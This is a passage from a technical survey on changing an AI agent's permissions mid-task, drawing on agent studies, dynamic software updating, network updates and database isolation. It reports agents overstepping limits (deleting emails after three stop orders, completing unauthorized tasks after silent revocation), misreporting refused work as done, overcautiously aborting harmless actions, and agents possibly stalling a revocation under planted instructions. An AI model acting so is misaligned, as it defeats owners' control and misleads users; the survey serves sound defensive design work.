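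So a refusal need not waste the work, at least when the instructions give the agent another place to put it. The test does not show that agents would find a permitted alternative by themselves. It also provides little evidence about Qwen and Gemma, which published anything in only 2 of their 32 runs and usually ran out of steps before they could.

The models did less well on the 18 service tasks. When the services enforced the rules, 42 runs per model still had an authorized way to finish, such as renewing an outdated condition. GPT found it in 30 of those runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 runs that its provider allowed. Sonnet never completed an unauthorized task after a notice, but in most of the 42 runs it didn't use the authorized way to finish either.

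### Showing, instructing and enforcing

A notice can be a line in a policy document or a direct order about the next step. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much this difference matters. A simulated user gives the agent a project plan and then asks for its steps out of order over 44 turns. Partway through, the user sends one message that cancels a step and removes a prerequisite from another, which both restricts and expands what the agent may do. The agent must decline the canceled step, wait where prerequisites are unfinished, and not repeat finished work unless the user orders it. An episode succeeds only if the agent handles every step correctly.

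The table gives success rates for 15-step projects, with 128 episodes behind each figure. "With reasoning" means that the model reasons before each reply.

| How the state of the project reaches the agent | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript: the agent has only the conversation | 32% | 50% | 63% |
| Checklist: every message comes with an accurate list of what is done, blocked or canceled | 36% | 59% | 88% |
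| Directive: a program tells the agent what to do about the step in question | 75% | 87% | 95% |
| Enforcement: the program also refuses forbidden steps | 97% | 98% | 93% |

The bottom row measures the accuracy of the gate's records and provides little information about the agent, because a trivial program that attempts everything the user mentions scores 99% or more behind the same gate. The other rows do measure the agent, and their most surprising result is that an accurate checklist has only a weak effect.

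Zhang and colleagues replayed the moments when the user mentioned a finished step again. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B repeated the work 21% of the time. In most of these replies, the model confirmed that the step's prerequisites were complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step itself was done. A checklist beside the request reduced the rate to 10%, and a direct instruction not to redo that step reduced it to 1%. When placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the conversation), the checklist had no effect and the instruction reduced the rate to 9%.

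These experiments concern the status of tasks, not permissions, but canceling a step is much like withdrawing permission for it. They suggest that editing a policy at the top of the conversation is less effective than having the program send the message "you may no longer do this" when the agent is about to take the forbidden action.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

The agent also has to keep the notice when the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. A rule stated only in the conversation is lost unless the summary repeats it.

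In February 2026, according to an account reproduced in Willison (2026), Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which apparently lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. Her screenshots show that she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it continued to run commands. She had to run to the computer to stop it.

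The incident is well documented, but some details are uncertain. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue herself attributed the behavior to compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed the instructions to "be proactive", had perhaps missed something, and hadn't figured that part out. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new orders to stop.

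Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a message prompted it to continue without authorizing any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the rule. When the user's next message restated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

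Whether an agent still follows a rule after its context is summarized depends heavily on where the rule is stored. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on tasks that a rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was visible, but after one summary, models broke it in 30% of runs. In a smaller test with three models, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 when it came from the agent's memory and 33 when it came from a tool's output. The rate did not rise when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness did not summarize. Chen used deliberately short summaries, which lose more rules than longer ones.

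The loss also depends on which model writes the summary. Three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, compared with 33% to 93% when DeepSeek or Claude wrote them. GLM itself broke the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of loss in long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, a summary by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules, one by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and one by GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The losses accumulate because each summary draws on the previous one. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost more than a third of the instructions about how to work or what not to touch, but only 6% of those about what to build. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue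 the task, which rarely includes prohibitions.

A permission change is most easily lost when it is announced in the conversation. If a summary keeps the original permission but drops the later withdrawal, the agent returns to the old rules with no sign that anything is missing. None of these studies measured that case, and Salle and colleagues list sessions with changing instructions as future work.

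The remedy is to keep the rules outside the summary and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect rules from the user's messages into a separate list. This retained over 90% of the rules, compared with 12% or less with summaries alone. However, their program adds each new rule to the end of the list, so the list could contain both a revised rule and the one it replaced. The system prompt is a safe place to store a rule, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the program should also repeat the rule at the relevant step.

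### What telling the agent achieves

Timely notice lets the agent avoid wasting effort on work it can no longer finish and choose another approach while one is still available. In the database move, an agent told after step 4 that it had lost control of the network could ask the owner to close the firewall, instead of discovering the problem at step 7.

Notice also makes an agent's reports more accurate, while enforcement without notice can protect the service but mislead the user. In tests with Qwen3.6-35B, Zhang and colleagues' gate refused 86 steps and told the agent only on the next turn. After 70 of those refusals, the agent's reply read as though the work was done. When the agent got the notice in the same turn, this happened after none of 89 refusals.

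Some models become too cautious when asked directly whether an action is valid. A simpler test by Santos-Grueiro showed the model whether the system had flagged an action as invalid, then required it to commit or abort. GPT committed only 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, requesting another check, which the test did not allow. Sonnet committed none of the flagged actions and 22 of the harmless ones.

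Telling an agent that its permissions have changed cannot guarantee that it will comply. The agent may ignore the notice, as in the 13 sessions where the user had just restated the rule, or lose it when its context is summarized. Even an agent that always obeys can act on a revoked permission if the revocation comes after it last checked its permissions, so the check at the commit point is still needed.

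### Whether stronger models need less enforcement

Better models could plausibly make most of this machinery unnecessary. After a notice, the three stronger models in the service study completed 1 unauthorized task in 95 runs, while Qwen and Gemma completed 25 in 72. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the points designed to trip up the agent, Qwen3.6-35B obeyed directives 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100%. DeepSeek succeeded in all 32 of its episodes from the transcript alone when it used reasoning and was told clearly that each step happens once. For Qwen3-235B with reasoning, enforcement had no significant advantage over directives.

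Enforcement can also make agents perform worse. Zhang and colleagues' gate uses a model to identify which step a request refers to. When they reworded the requests, the success rate with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, because the gate sometimes matched requests to the wrong step and blocked legitimate work. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognize from ordinary text when something is due, a gate that enforced its own judgment reduced Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%.

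But stronger models do not always need less enforcement. On an airline customer-service test, the gate raised the larger Qwen model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help the smaller one, which rarely attempted a forbidden change. The strong models' obedience also reduces how often an enforcement point has to refuse an action only when they know about the change. When the revocation was silent, GPT and Sonnet completed 55 of 72 service tasks without authorization, and all 12 of the strong models' unprotected OpenHands runs published to production.

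## Choosing a safe moment for the change

In the database move, much of the harm comes from when the owner changes the permissions. If the same change had come after step 7, the agent would already have closed the firewall rule and would no longer have needed the permission it lost. Notices and enforcement points don't help with this, because neither affects when the owner makes the change.

Engineers have studied for more than thirty years when it is safe to replace parts of a program while it runs, which is called dynamic software updating. Changing an agent's permissions in the middle of a task carries a similar risk, because a job that may work well under either the old version or the new one can go wrong when it runs partly under each. Engineers have found several exact conditions for a safe moment, which differ in how long the update has to wait and in what they guarantee.

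### Why no test can find every safe moment

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) showed in *A formal framework for on-line software version change* that the validity of an update to a running program is in general undecidable. This means that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, update and moment, whether the update is safe at that moment.

Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, give a short proof. A program has to return 0, and it does so by computing *g*(*g*(2)). An update replaces the function *g*:

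- In the old version, *g* returns 0 for every input.
- In the new version, *g*(2) is 1 and *g*(1) is 0. For any other input, *g* first runs some program *h* and then returns 0.

Each version is correct by itself. The old one computes *g*(2) = 0 and then *g*(0) = 0, and the new one computes *g*(2) = 1 and then *g*(1) = 0. If the update arrives between the two calls, the inner call has already returned 0 under the old version, so the outer call is *g*(0) under the new version, which runs *h*. The program then returns 0 only if *h* eventually stops. A tool that could determine whether this update is safe could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that.

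Neither version alone ever runs *h* here, just as neither version of the owner's rules alone leaves the firewall open. The limit also applies to agents, because an agent with a command shell can run any program between two steps, so no tool can always predict whether the agent will need a permission again. Any practical test must therefore misjudge some moments. A cautious test accepts only safe moments but also rejects some safe ones.

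### Quiescence, tranquillity and version consistency

Quiescence, which Kramer and Magee defined in 1990, is the most cautious of the standard conditions. A component is quiescent when it is not taking part in any unfinished transaction and will not start a new one. A transaction is a sequence of actions that does one job and finishes in bounded time. To reach quiescence, the updating system lets current transactions finish and holds back every other component that might call the one being replaced, directly or through others.

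Baresi and colleagues compare the conditions on a small web system. A component called Portal gets a login token from another, Auth, and passes it to a third, Proc, which does the actual work. Proc calls Auth to check the token and then uses a database. The update gives Auth a new encryption method that can't read tokens made with the old one.

Under quiescence, this update must wait until the whole session is over, although Auth is idle for most of it. In 2007, Vandewoude and colleagues proposed a looser condition called tranquillity, which allows an idle component to change if each transaction in progress has either finished with it or not used it yet. But they consider only a transaction and the calls it makes directly, and they assume that calls further down are independent.

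That assumption fails in the web system. Once Auth has issued the token, Portal has finished with Auth and Proc has not yet used it, so Auth is tranquil. If the update happens then, the new Auth receives a token that the old Auth encrypted, and the check fails.

Version consistency, which the same group first proposed in 2011, covers the whole tree of calls. Write ext(*T*) for a transaction *T* together with everything it starts, directly or indirectly:

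> *T* is version consistent if ext(*T*) does not mix parts that ran on the old version of the component with parts that ran on the new version.

No single component can check this directly, so Baresi and colleagues use a local test called freeness. Each component keeps two kinds of mark for every session. A future mark means the session may still use the component through a particular caller, and a past mark means it has already done so. The system sets the future marks before the session makes its first call and removes each one when that caller will not use the component again in that session. A component is free when it is idle and no session has both kinds of mark on it. Updating a free component cannot split a session, because a split session would have used the component before the update and would need it again afterwards.

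The table shows what each condition permits during one session, if nobody else is using the system.

| Moment | Quiescence | Tranquillity | Version consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Portal asks for a token | Wait | Update | Update |
| While Auth makes the token | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Between issuing the token and checking it | Wait | Update, which breaks the session | Wait |
| After the check, while Proc uses the database | Wait | Update | Update |
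| After the session | Update | Update | Update |

When agents delegate work, checking each agent separately can fail in the same way as tranquillity. Suppose the agent moving the database opens the firewall itself and leaves step 7 to a helper agent. Separate checks would show that the first agent has finished using the network permission and the second has not started. If the system withdrew the permission at that point, the firewall would stay open because the helper could no longer close it. The test has to cover the whole unit of work, whichever agents carry it out.

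### What the waiting costs

Baresi and colleagues measured the delays on a travel-booking application that had 14 components and normally took about 2.9 seconds to answer a request. They tried three ways of reaching a free moment. The system can wait for one. It can block new sessions from using the component while the sessions that have already used it finish. Or it can run both versions side by side, sending sessions that have used the old version back to it and all others to the new one.

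The table gives the delay that an update added to users' requests, with a new request arriving every 150 milliseconds on average.

| Method | Updating the currency converter | Updating the trip service |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescence | Up to 3 seconds | About the same |
| Version consistency, waiting | Negligible | No free moment within 30 seconds |
| Version consistency, blocking | Negligible | Up to 2 seconds |
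| Version consistency, both versions at once | Negligible | Under half a second |

The two components differ because each session uses the currency converter only near its start, whereas several components use the trip service repeatedly. Tranquillity broke consistency in 5% to 10% of cases. In the group's earlier simulations of many random systems, updates based on version consistency finished on average 20% sooner than those based on quiescence and caused 50% less disruption. Version consistency was not always less disruptive, since for one heavily shared component under high load, blocking caused 20% to 30% more disruption per affected request than quiescence did.

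All three methods have counterparts for permissions. An owner who withdraws a grant could let everyone keep using it until a free moment comes, refuse it to any unit of work that hasn't used it yet, or keep the old rules for units already under way and apply the new ones to the rest. The last option is like running two versions at once, which was the least disruptive method for software, where the old version is only out of date. It is less attractive for withdrawing a dangerous grant, because units already under way could keep using it.

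### What a unit has used and what it still needs

Version consistency for distributed systems grew out of a rule for single programs, which Neamtiu, Hicks and colleagues (2008) set out in *Contextual Effects for Version-Consistent Dynamic Software Updating and Safe Concurrent Programming*. Their example is vsftpd, a file server. In the old version, the function that handles a command also logs it. In the new version, the main loop logs the command after the function returns. If the update arrives just before the loop calls the function, the old loop calls the new function, and the server carries out the command without logging it because neither piece of code writes the entry.

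To prevent this, the programmer marks a block of code that has to run as one version. At each point where an update might happen, the system compares three sets:

- the prior effect, α, which is everything the block has used so far
- the future effect, ω, which is everything it may still use
- the update's own effect, ε, which is everything the update changes

It then decides as follows:

1. If α and ε have nothing in common, apply the update. Everything the block has used is the same in both versions, so the block counts as all new.
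2. If ω and ε have nothing in common, apply the update. The block will use nothing that has changed, so it counts as all old.
3. Otherwise, carry on with the old version and try again at the next point.

Suppose a block calls function *f*, writes to variable *v* and then calls function *g*, and an update arrives just before the call to *g*. The prior effect is {*f*, *v*} and the future effect is {*g*}. An update to *f* or *g* alone can go ahead, but an update to both has to wait.

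Neamtiu and colleagues proved, for a small model language, that programs obeying the rule are version consistent. They then tested the rule on twelve real updates to vsftpd, each with 344 to 484 candidate points. For ten of the updates, only 8 or 9 points passed, and about a third of those were in code that never runs. That is still more than the two points they had previously chosen by hand. The numbers were low partly because the analysis treated a large, heavily used record as a single item, so using one field early and a different field later looked like a conflict.

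### The rule applied to the database move

For permissions, α is the set of permissions a unit of work has used, ω is the set it may still need, and ε is the set the owner is changing. In the database move, the relevant unit is the outer one, steps 2 to 7.

| Change | Already used in the unit? | Still needed in the unit? | Decision after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval for deletions | No | No | Apply at once |
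| Withdraw all permission over network settings | Yes, in step 2 | Yes, in step 7 | Wait until after step 7 |
| Withdraw only the permission to open firewall rules | Yes, in step 2 | No | Apply at once |

The deletion rule can take effect immediately because step 8 lies outside the unit. The agent has to keep its network permission until the firewall is closed, unless the owner finds another way to get it closed. One way, shown in the last row, is to split the permission so that the agent can no longer open anything new but can still close what it opened. This removes the needless conflict caused by having one permission for all network settings, which is the same sort of conflict that the large record causes in vsftpd.

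The inner unit, steps 3 to 6, doesn't change this result. Under Neamtiu and colleagues' treatment of nested blocks, whatever the outer block has used or still needs also counts inside the inner one, so the network permission is protected there too. What an inner block uses, however, doesn't count against the outer one. This suits inner blocks that are largely independent of their surroundings, but an outer block could then use the old version of something in one inner block and the new version in the next.

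The owner must submit the two changes separately, because if they are combined, the network permission conflicts with the unit and the deletion rule has to wait too. But splitting a change can also defeat the timing rule. In the earlier example, a change bans the export of customer records and permits mail to outsiders. Suppose the export and the mail belong to one unit and the agent has just done the export. A single change would have to wait, but if it is split in two, both parts get through, because the ban affects nothing the unit still needs and the mail permission affects nothing it has used. The agent can then mail the records out. To prevent this, a unit that has once counted as all old must keep counting as old until it ends, so later changes may not touch anything it still needs.

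The rule also has a gap when the change tightens permissions. Suppose that after step 4 the owner withdraws the permission to change the application's settings, which the agent needs for step 6 and has not yet used. The rule allows this at once, because the unit can count as running entirely under the new rules. The agent then copies the orders, fails at step 6 and leaves the application unable to write. This still satisfies version consistency, because the agent would have ended in the same place if the new rules had applied from the start. The problem rarely arises in software updating, where Baresi and colleagues assume that both versions are correct and can complete every transaction, but a new set of permissions may forbid the job. For permissions, the first case should therefore apply only if the new rules allow everything the unit needs to finish, or if the unit has not yet had any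 effect.

### Stamping requests with a version

Computer networks have a similar problem, because packets are always in transit when an operator changes the rules. Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Abstractions for Network Update*, describe a network that must block remote logins from guests and unknown machines but allow them from students and faculty. An entry switch sends each group to one of three filters. At first, filter 1 screens guests and unknown machines, and filter 2 lets students through unchecked. The operator wants to move the guests to filter 2 and the students to filter 3. If filter 2 starts screening first, it blocks students' remote logins. If the entry switch changes first, guests pass through filter 2 unchecked. A safe order exists for this change, but not for every change.

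Even if every switch changes at the same instant, a packet halfway across the network is handled under the old rules for the first half of its route and the new rules for the second. Checking each of an agent's steps against the current rules creates the same problem, which is why that policy left the firewall open even when the change reached every component at once.

Reitblatt and colleagues instead guarantee per-packet consistency, under which each packet meets only the old rules or only the new ones. Each packet carries a version number. *PPCU* (2016), a technical report on network updates, gives the procedure:

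1. Install the new rules on every internal switch, set to apply only to packets with the new number, and leave the old rules in place.
2. Have the switches at the edge of the network put the new number on all incoming packets.
3. Wait until every packet with the old number has left the network, then remove the old rules.

An agent's requests could carry version numbers too. A request corresponds to a packet, but a unit of work consists of many requests, so the closer match is what Reitblatt and colleagues call per-flow consistency, in which the same rules apply to all packets of a connection. The program that runs the agent would stamp each unit with the version in force when it began, and every request in the unit, including those from helper agents, would carry that stamp. Each enforcement point would keep both rule sets and apply the one that matches the stamp. The strict version checks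 in Shu's and in Zhang and Lyu's systems do the opposite, holding back an action if the policy has changed since the action was authorized.

In the database move, stamping gives a better result than any of the three simple policies. Steps 2 to 7 run under the old rules, so the application works and the firewall ends up closed. Step 8 begins after the change and gets the new stamp, so the deletion waits for a person. However, the agent keeps its full network permission until step 7. An agent's unit of work may last for hours, much longer than a packet stays in a network, and the old grant remains usable for all that time. The outside services that enforce permissions would also have to recognize the stamps, and the model must not be able to write its own, because it could then choose which rules apply.

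Reitblatt and colleagues proved, and checked with the proof assistant Coq, that any property of individual packets' paths that holds under both the old and the new configuration also holds throughout an update made with their method. The operator need not list these properties in advance. For agents, the equivalent guarantee would cover each unit of work by itself, but not totals across units. Suppose the old rules allow a team to spend $1,000 on travel and nothing on software, and the new rules allow the reverse. One unit under the old rules and another under the new rules could together spend $2,000, although neither set of rules allows more than $1,000.

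### When nobody knows the agent's next steps

Quiescence and stamping work without predicting a transaction's steps, because they let all work already under way finish under the old version. Tranquillity, freeness and the rule for single programs depend on knowing what a transaction may still use. Neamtiu and colleagues determined this by analyzing the program's source code, and Baresi and colleagues did much the same with compiled code. An agent decides its steps as it goes, so they can't be read from code in advance.

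The theory requires only that the forecast leave nothing out. Baresi and colleagues note that overestimating future use is safe and merely delays the update. With no information about future use, their method becomes similar to quiescence. An owner could likewise assume that a unit may still need every permission it holds. The unit could then not count as all old for any change to those permissions until it ended, but it could still count as all new if the log showed that the agent hadn't used the permissions being changed. For this, the log must be complete, including anything the agent did through a command shell. The owner can use the log to rule out a mixture of versions, but not to determine whether the agent is about to be stranded.

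The agent, or whoever assigns the task, can improve the forecast by listing the permissions a unit needs before the unit begins. The enforcement points then refuse anything not on the list, so if the agent turns out to need something else, it has to stop and ask. Such a list is easy to write for steps 2 to 7 of the database move, but for a task such as finding out why a server is slow, it would probably be too broad to be much use.

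Neamtiu and colleagues also consider applying the update at once, without a forecast. The system would record what the block actually uses and roll the block back if it had mixed versions. They point out that this generally rules out input and output inside the block, because the system can't undo them. Agents act mostly through input and output, so the method would suit only work that stays in a test copy until the end.

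### When the safe moment never comes

A busy system may never have a free moment. Simple waiting found none in the trip service within 30 seconds whenever requests arrived less than half a second apart. *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* (Mlinaric and Mornar, 2025) describes a function with a long-running loop, whose code programmers have to divide up in advance. An agent that watches a mailbox all year works like such a loop. If its whole run counts as one unit, no permission it uses regularly can ever change, so someone has to decide beforehand where a unit ends, for example after each message.

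Blocking and running two versions both avoid an endless wait, as long as every unit ends. But blocking can cause a deadlock. If the system blocks a unit that has locked a file, and another unit that must finish first needs that file, neither can proceed. Baresi and colleagues suggest detecting the deadlock and letting the blocked unit go ahead.

A more serious objection is that an agent might delay the change on purpose. The theory assumes that components finish in bounded time and correctly report what they may still use. An agent following an attacker's planted instructions could keep a unit open indefinitely or keep declaring that it needs the permission. An agent could also delay the change unintentionally by repeatedly retrying a step that can't succeed.

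The program around the agent, instead of the agent, should decide where units begin and end and what they need, and should set a time limit on each unit when it starts. While a change is waiting, the enforcement point can also narrow the disputed permission to the steps that justify the wait. In the database move, the agent would keep only the power to close the one rule it had opened, so stalling would gain it very little. If the time limit runs out first, the owner still has to choose between leaving the plan unfinished and waiting longer. If the agent may be under someone else's control, leaving the plan unfinished is usually less harmful.

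### Consistent but still wrong

Hayden (2012), in the dissertation *Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates*, argues that no general criterion can establish that an update is correct. Under one definition Hayden criticizes, used by Gupta and colleagues, an update is valid if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. In Hayden's counterexample, which is in effect a permission change, a new version of vsftpd limits the number of connections from any one machine. If a machine already has more connections than the limit and keeps them open, the server never reaches a state the new version could have produced. The update is therefore invalid under the definition, although most people would want to keep those connections. An update that cuts off every user would be valid, even though it defeats the purpose of updating without a restart.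 The same difficulty arises when an owner lowers an agent's spending limit to $500 after it has spent $800.

Hayden also tested how well automatic rules choose the moment for an update. The tests applied real updates to three servers (vsftpd, OpenSSH and ngIRCd) in 14.2 million runs, each with an update at a different point.

| Rule for choosing the moment | Failing runs it allowed | Share of the harmless moments it allowed |
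|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 million | All |
| No function that the update changes may be running | About 495 | 59% |
| Running code must not go on to use anything whose type has changed | About 49,000 | 68% |
| Only at points a developer chose, between one request and the next | 0 | 0.14% |

The developers chose only a few points, but the servers reached them so often that the extra delay was usually less than a millisecond. An agent may take much longer between such points.

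Hayden did not test Neamtiu and colleagues' rule, which could have prevented some of the failures. In OpenSSH, for example, the old server sent the client a packet, and the client later returned it to the new server, which expected a longer one. The update had changed both the function that sends the packet and the one that reads it, so the rule would have delayed the update, but only if someone had marked the exchange as a single unit. This supports Hayden's broader point that a person has to specify which steps belong together.

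Hayden proposes that developers write down what a program's users should experience across an update and test for it. Some of these requirements apply to both versions, and others only after the update. An owner could do the same for the database move. Whenever the change arrives, the task must end with the application able to write and the firewall closed. After the change, nobody may delete the old copy without a person's approval. Withdrawing the permission needed for step 6 would violate the first requirement, even though it satisfies version consistency.

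## Ordering a permission change among the agent's actions

An urgent change to an agent's permissions can't always wait for a safe moment, so it may arrive while agents are acting. It must then be clear which actions came before the change and which came after. Database engineers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1970s, because many people read and alter the same records at once. Their methods apply to permissions if the system treats the rule set as another record, which every action reads and every permission change writes to.

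### Serializability and snapshot isolation

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that takes a database from one consistent state to another. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines two operations as conflicting if they belong to different transactions, touch the same item, and at least one is a write. A set of overlapping transactions is serializable if its conflicts occur in the same order as in some run that executes the transactions one at a time.

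Many databases offer a weaker guarantee, snapshot isolation, which lets more transactions run at once:

1. A transaction reads from a snapshot of the data as it stood when the transaction started.
2. When the transaction is ready to commit, the database looks for other transactions that have committed since then and wrote to any of the same items.
3. If it finds one, it aborts the transaction. Otherwise the transaction commits.

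Step 2 compares writes only with other writes. This is a problem for permissions because an action normally reads the rules without writing to them.

Suppose a company wants to stop its agents from transferring money. The administrator's procedure is to look for pending transfers, cancel any that exist, and then forbid new ones. The agent's procedure is to read the rule and create a transfer if the rule allows it. The two overlap as follows:

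| Moment | Administrator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for pending transfers and finds none | |
| 2 | | Reads the rule, which allows transfers |
| 3 | Changes the rule to forbid transfers | |
| 4 | | Creates a transfer |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

In the usual notation, *r* is a read, *w* a write and *c* a commit, and the administrator is transaction 1:

> *r*₁[transfers] *r*₂[rule] *w*₁[rule] *w*₂[transfers] *c*₁ *c*₂

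Snapshot isolation lets both commit, because the administrator wrote only to the rule and the agent only to the list of transfers. The company now forbids transfers but still has one pending. No serial order produces this result. If the administrator had gone first, the agent would have read the new rule and created no transfer. If the agent had gone first, the administrator would have found the transfer and canceled it.

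*A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) uses the same pattern of reads and writes to show that snapshot isolation is not serializable. Database engineers call the anomaly write skew. A similar anomaly can break a limit on a total. In an example from Berenson and colleagues, a set of tasks may not exceed eight hours in total, but two transactions each read a total of seven hours and add one more, which brings it to nine. Peng's two agents overspent their team's daily budget in much the same way.

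Locks can prevent the anomaly. The agent locks the rule when reading it, and the administrator locks the whole set of pending transfers, including any that don't exist yet. If every transaction locks whatever it uses, and takes no new locks once it has released one, the result is always serializable. But in this example the agent and the administrator would each wait for the other, so the database would have to cancel one transaction and restart it. Alternatively, every action could write something trivial to the rule's record, so that step 2 detects the conflict, but then any two agents acting under the same rule would also conflict with each other.

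### Why the order has to match real time

Serializability requires that some serial order exist, but not that it match the order in which things happened. If an owner revokes a grant at noon and receives confirmation, an agent can still read an out-of-date copy of the rules at 12:05 and make a transfer. The two transactions count as serializable because the outcome is the same as if the transfer had come first, even though the agent moved money after the owner was told the grant had been revoked. Snapshot isolation doesn't prevent this either, because its definition allows a snapshot from any time before the transaction's first read.

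Strict serializability, also called external consistency, adds the requirement that if one transaction finishes before another begins, it must also come first in the serial order. The revocation would then apply to the transfer at 12:05.

Overlapping transactions can still go in either order. If an agent starts a transaction at 11 a.m., reads the rules and commits a transfer at 2 p.m., the transaction overlaps with the revocation at noon. The transfer may therefore be ordered before the revocation, even though the money moved two hours after it. Strict serializability protects an owner only against transactions that start after the revocation is complete, so it helps little if a transaction lasts as long as an agent's task.

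### Zanzibar and the "new enemy"

Google's authorization system, Zanzibar, applies external consistency to permissions (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019). It stores more than two trillion permission records for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube, with copies in more than 30 places around the world. A copy can be slightly out of date, which leads to what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem. In one example, Alice removes Bob's access to a document and then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If the system checks Bob's access against an old copy of the permissions, Bob can read the new material.

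Always consulting the newest permissions would prevent this, but it would require slow communication between distant data centers. Zanzibar instead gives each permission change a timestamp. If one change could have influenced another, the first gets the earlier timestamp. The system then protects new material with a token, or "zookie":

1. When Charlie is about to save the new material, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may do so. Zanzibar checks this against the latest permissions.
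2. If he may, Zanzibar returns a token that contains the current timestamp, and the service stores it with the new material.
3. When Bob tries to read the document, the service sends the token with its request, and Zanzibar uses permissions at least as recent as the token.

Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the material, so any copy of the permissions at least as recent as the token includes the removal. Most checks remain fast because the token is usually old enough that a nearby copy of the permissions is at least as recent. Checks with tokens more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer tokens, and half of the checks with older tokens took no more than about 3 milliseconds.

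An owner could use the same method with an agent. Revoking a permission would return a token, and the program that runs the agent would attach it to every later request, so that no enforcement point could apply rules older than the revocation. This works only if the token reaches the program. The token prevents the use of old permissions on new material, but Zanzibar's check on Charlie does not have to be part of the transaction that saves his material. If Alice removed him between the check and the save, his change would still go through.

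### Checking policy versions together with the data

A task may depend on several services, each with its own copy of the rules, and on credentials that the system collects at different times. The first credential may lapse before the last one arrives. In *Safety and Consistency in Policy-Based Authorization Systems*, Lee and Winslett (2006) showed that the most intuitive notion of consistency for such collections can fail to provide even basic safety. They proposed stronger levels of consistency, with algorithms that achieve each with little overhead. They also argued that the level required depends only on the security needs of whoever evaluates the policy, so the other parties have little reason to join a complicated scheme. Agents often depend on outside companies, which may likewise have little reason to take part.

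Iskander, Trainor and colleagues (2014), in *Balancing Performance, Accuracy, and Precision for Secure Cloud Transactions*, come closest to treating the rules as part of the transaction. They define two levels of agreement. Under view consistency, all the servers in a transaction use the same version of the policy, which may be an old one. Under global consistency, they all use the latest version. Either level can be combined with four ways of timing the checks:

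| Approach | When the servers check permission | If the policy changes partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | Only at commit | The final check uses the version the servers agree on |
| Punctual | At each operation and again at commit | The final check can reverse an earlier approval |
| Incremental punctual | At each operation, requiring the same version as before | The transaction aborts |
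| Continuous | At each operation, rechecking earlier ones if the version is new | Servers update, and the transaction aborts if an earlier operation is no longer allowed |

The final check uses an algorithm called two-phase validation commit:

1. A coordinator asks every server whether the data meets its constraints, whether the permissions hold, and which version of the policy it used.
2. If any server reports a problem with the data, the coordinator aborts the transaction.
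3. If the versions differ, the coordinator tells the servers that are behind to update and check again.
4. Once the versions match, the transaction commits if every permission holds and aborts if any does not.

For global consistency, the coordinator also requests the policy's latest version number from a master server. However, the algorithm doesn't prevent the policy from changing just after the coordinator's last request.

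In simulations with up to 50 operations on up to 25 servers, the deferred approach took essentially the same time as an ordinary commit with no permission checks. The incremental approach was the slowest because every policy change forced a restart. But Iskander and colleagues assumed that every permission check would succeed, so their timings include agreeing on a version but not undoing work after a real revocation.

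Undoing work is the harder part for agents. If steps 2 to 7 of the database move formed one such transaction, the final check would fail because the agent had lost its network permission, and every server would roll back. A database can keep its changes provisional until that check, but a firewall can't, because the agent can copy the data only if the rule is actually open.

### How fresh a permission must be

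Some enforcement points, such as a laptop working offline, cannot always check the latest rules. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) describes a group of people who share encrypted files. Each person's computer refreshes its copy of the permissions from time to time. Suppose an administrator removes a member just after a refresh, and someone then adds a new file. The removed member's computer still lists them as a member, so it would open a file they were never entitled to see. This is very close to the new enemy problem.

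Krishnan and colleagues define two properties that limit the damage:

- **Weak stale-safety** requires that a refresh has confirmed the permission, either before or after the request. Any later refresh that happens before the action must confirm it too.
- **Strong stale-safety** requires a refresh that confirms the permission after the request and before the action.

Under the weak property, the removed member can still open old files until the next refresh, but can't open the new one, because no refresh has confirmed their access to it. Each property also has a timed version, which limits how old the request and the refresh can be when the action takes place.

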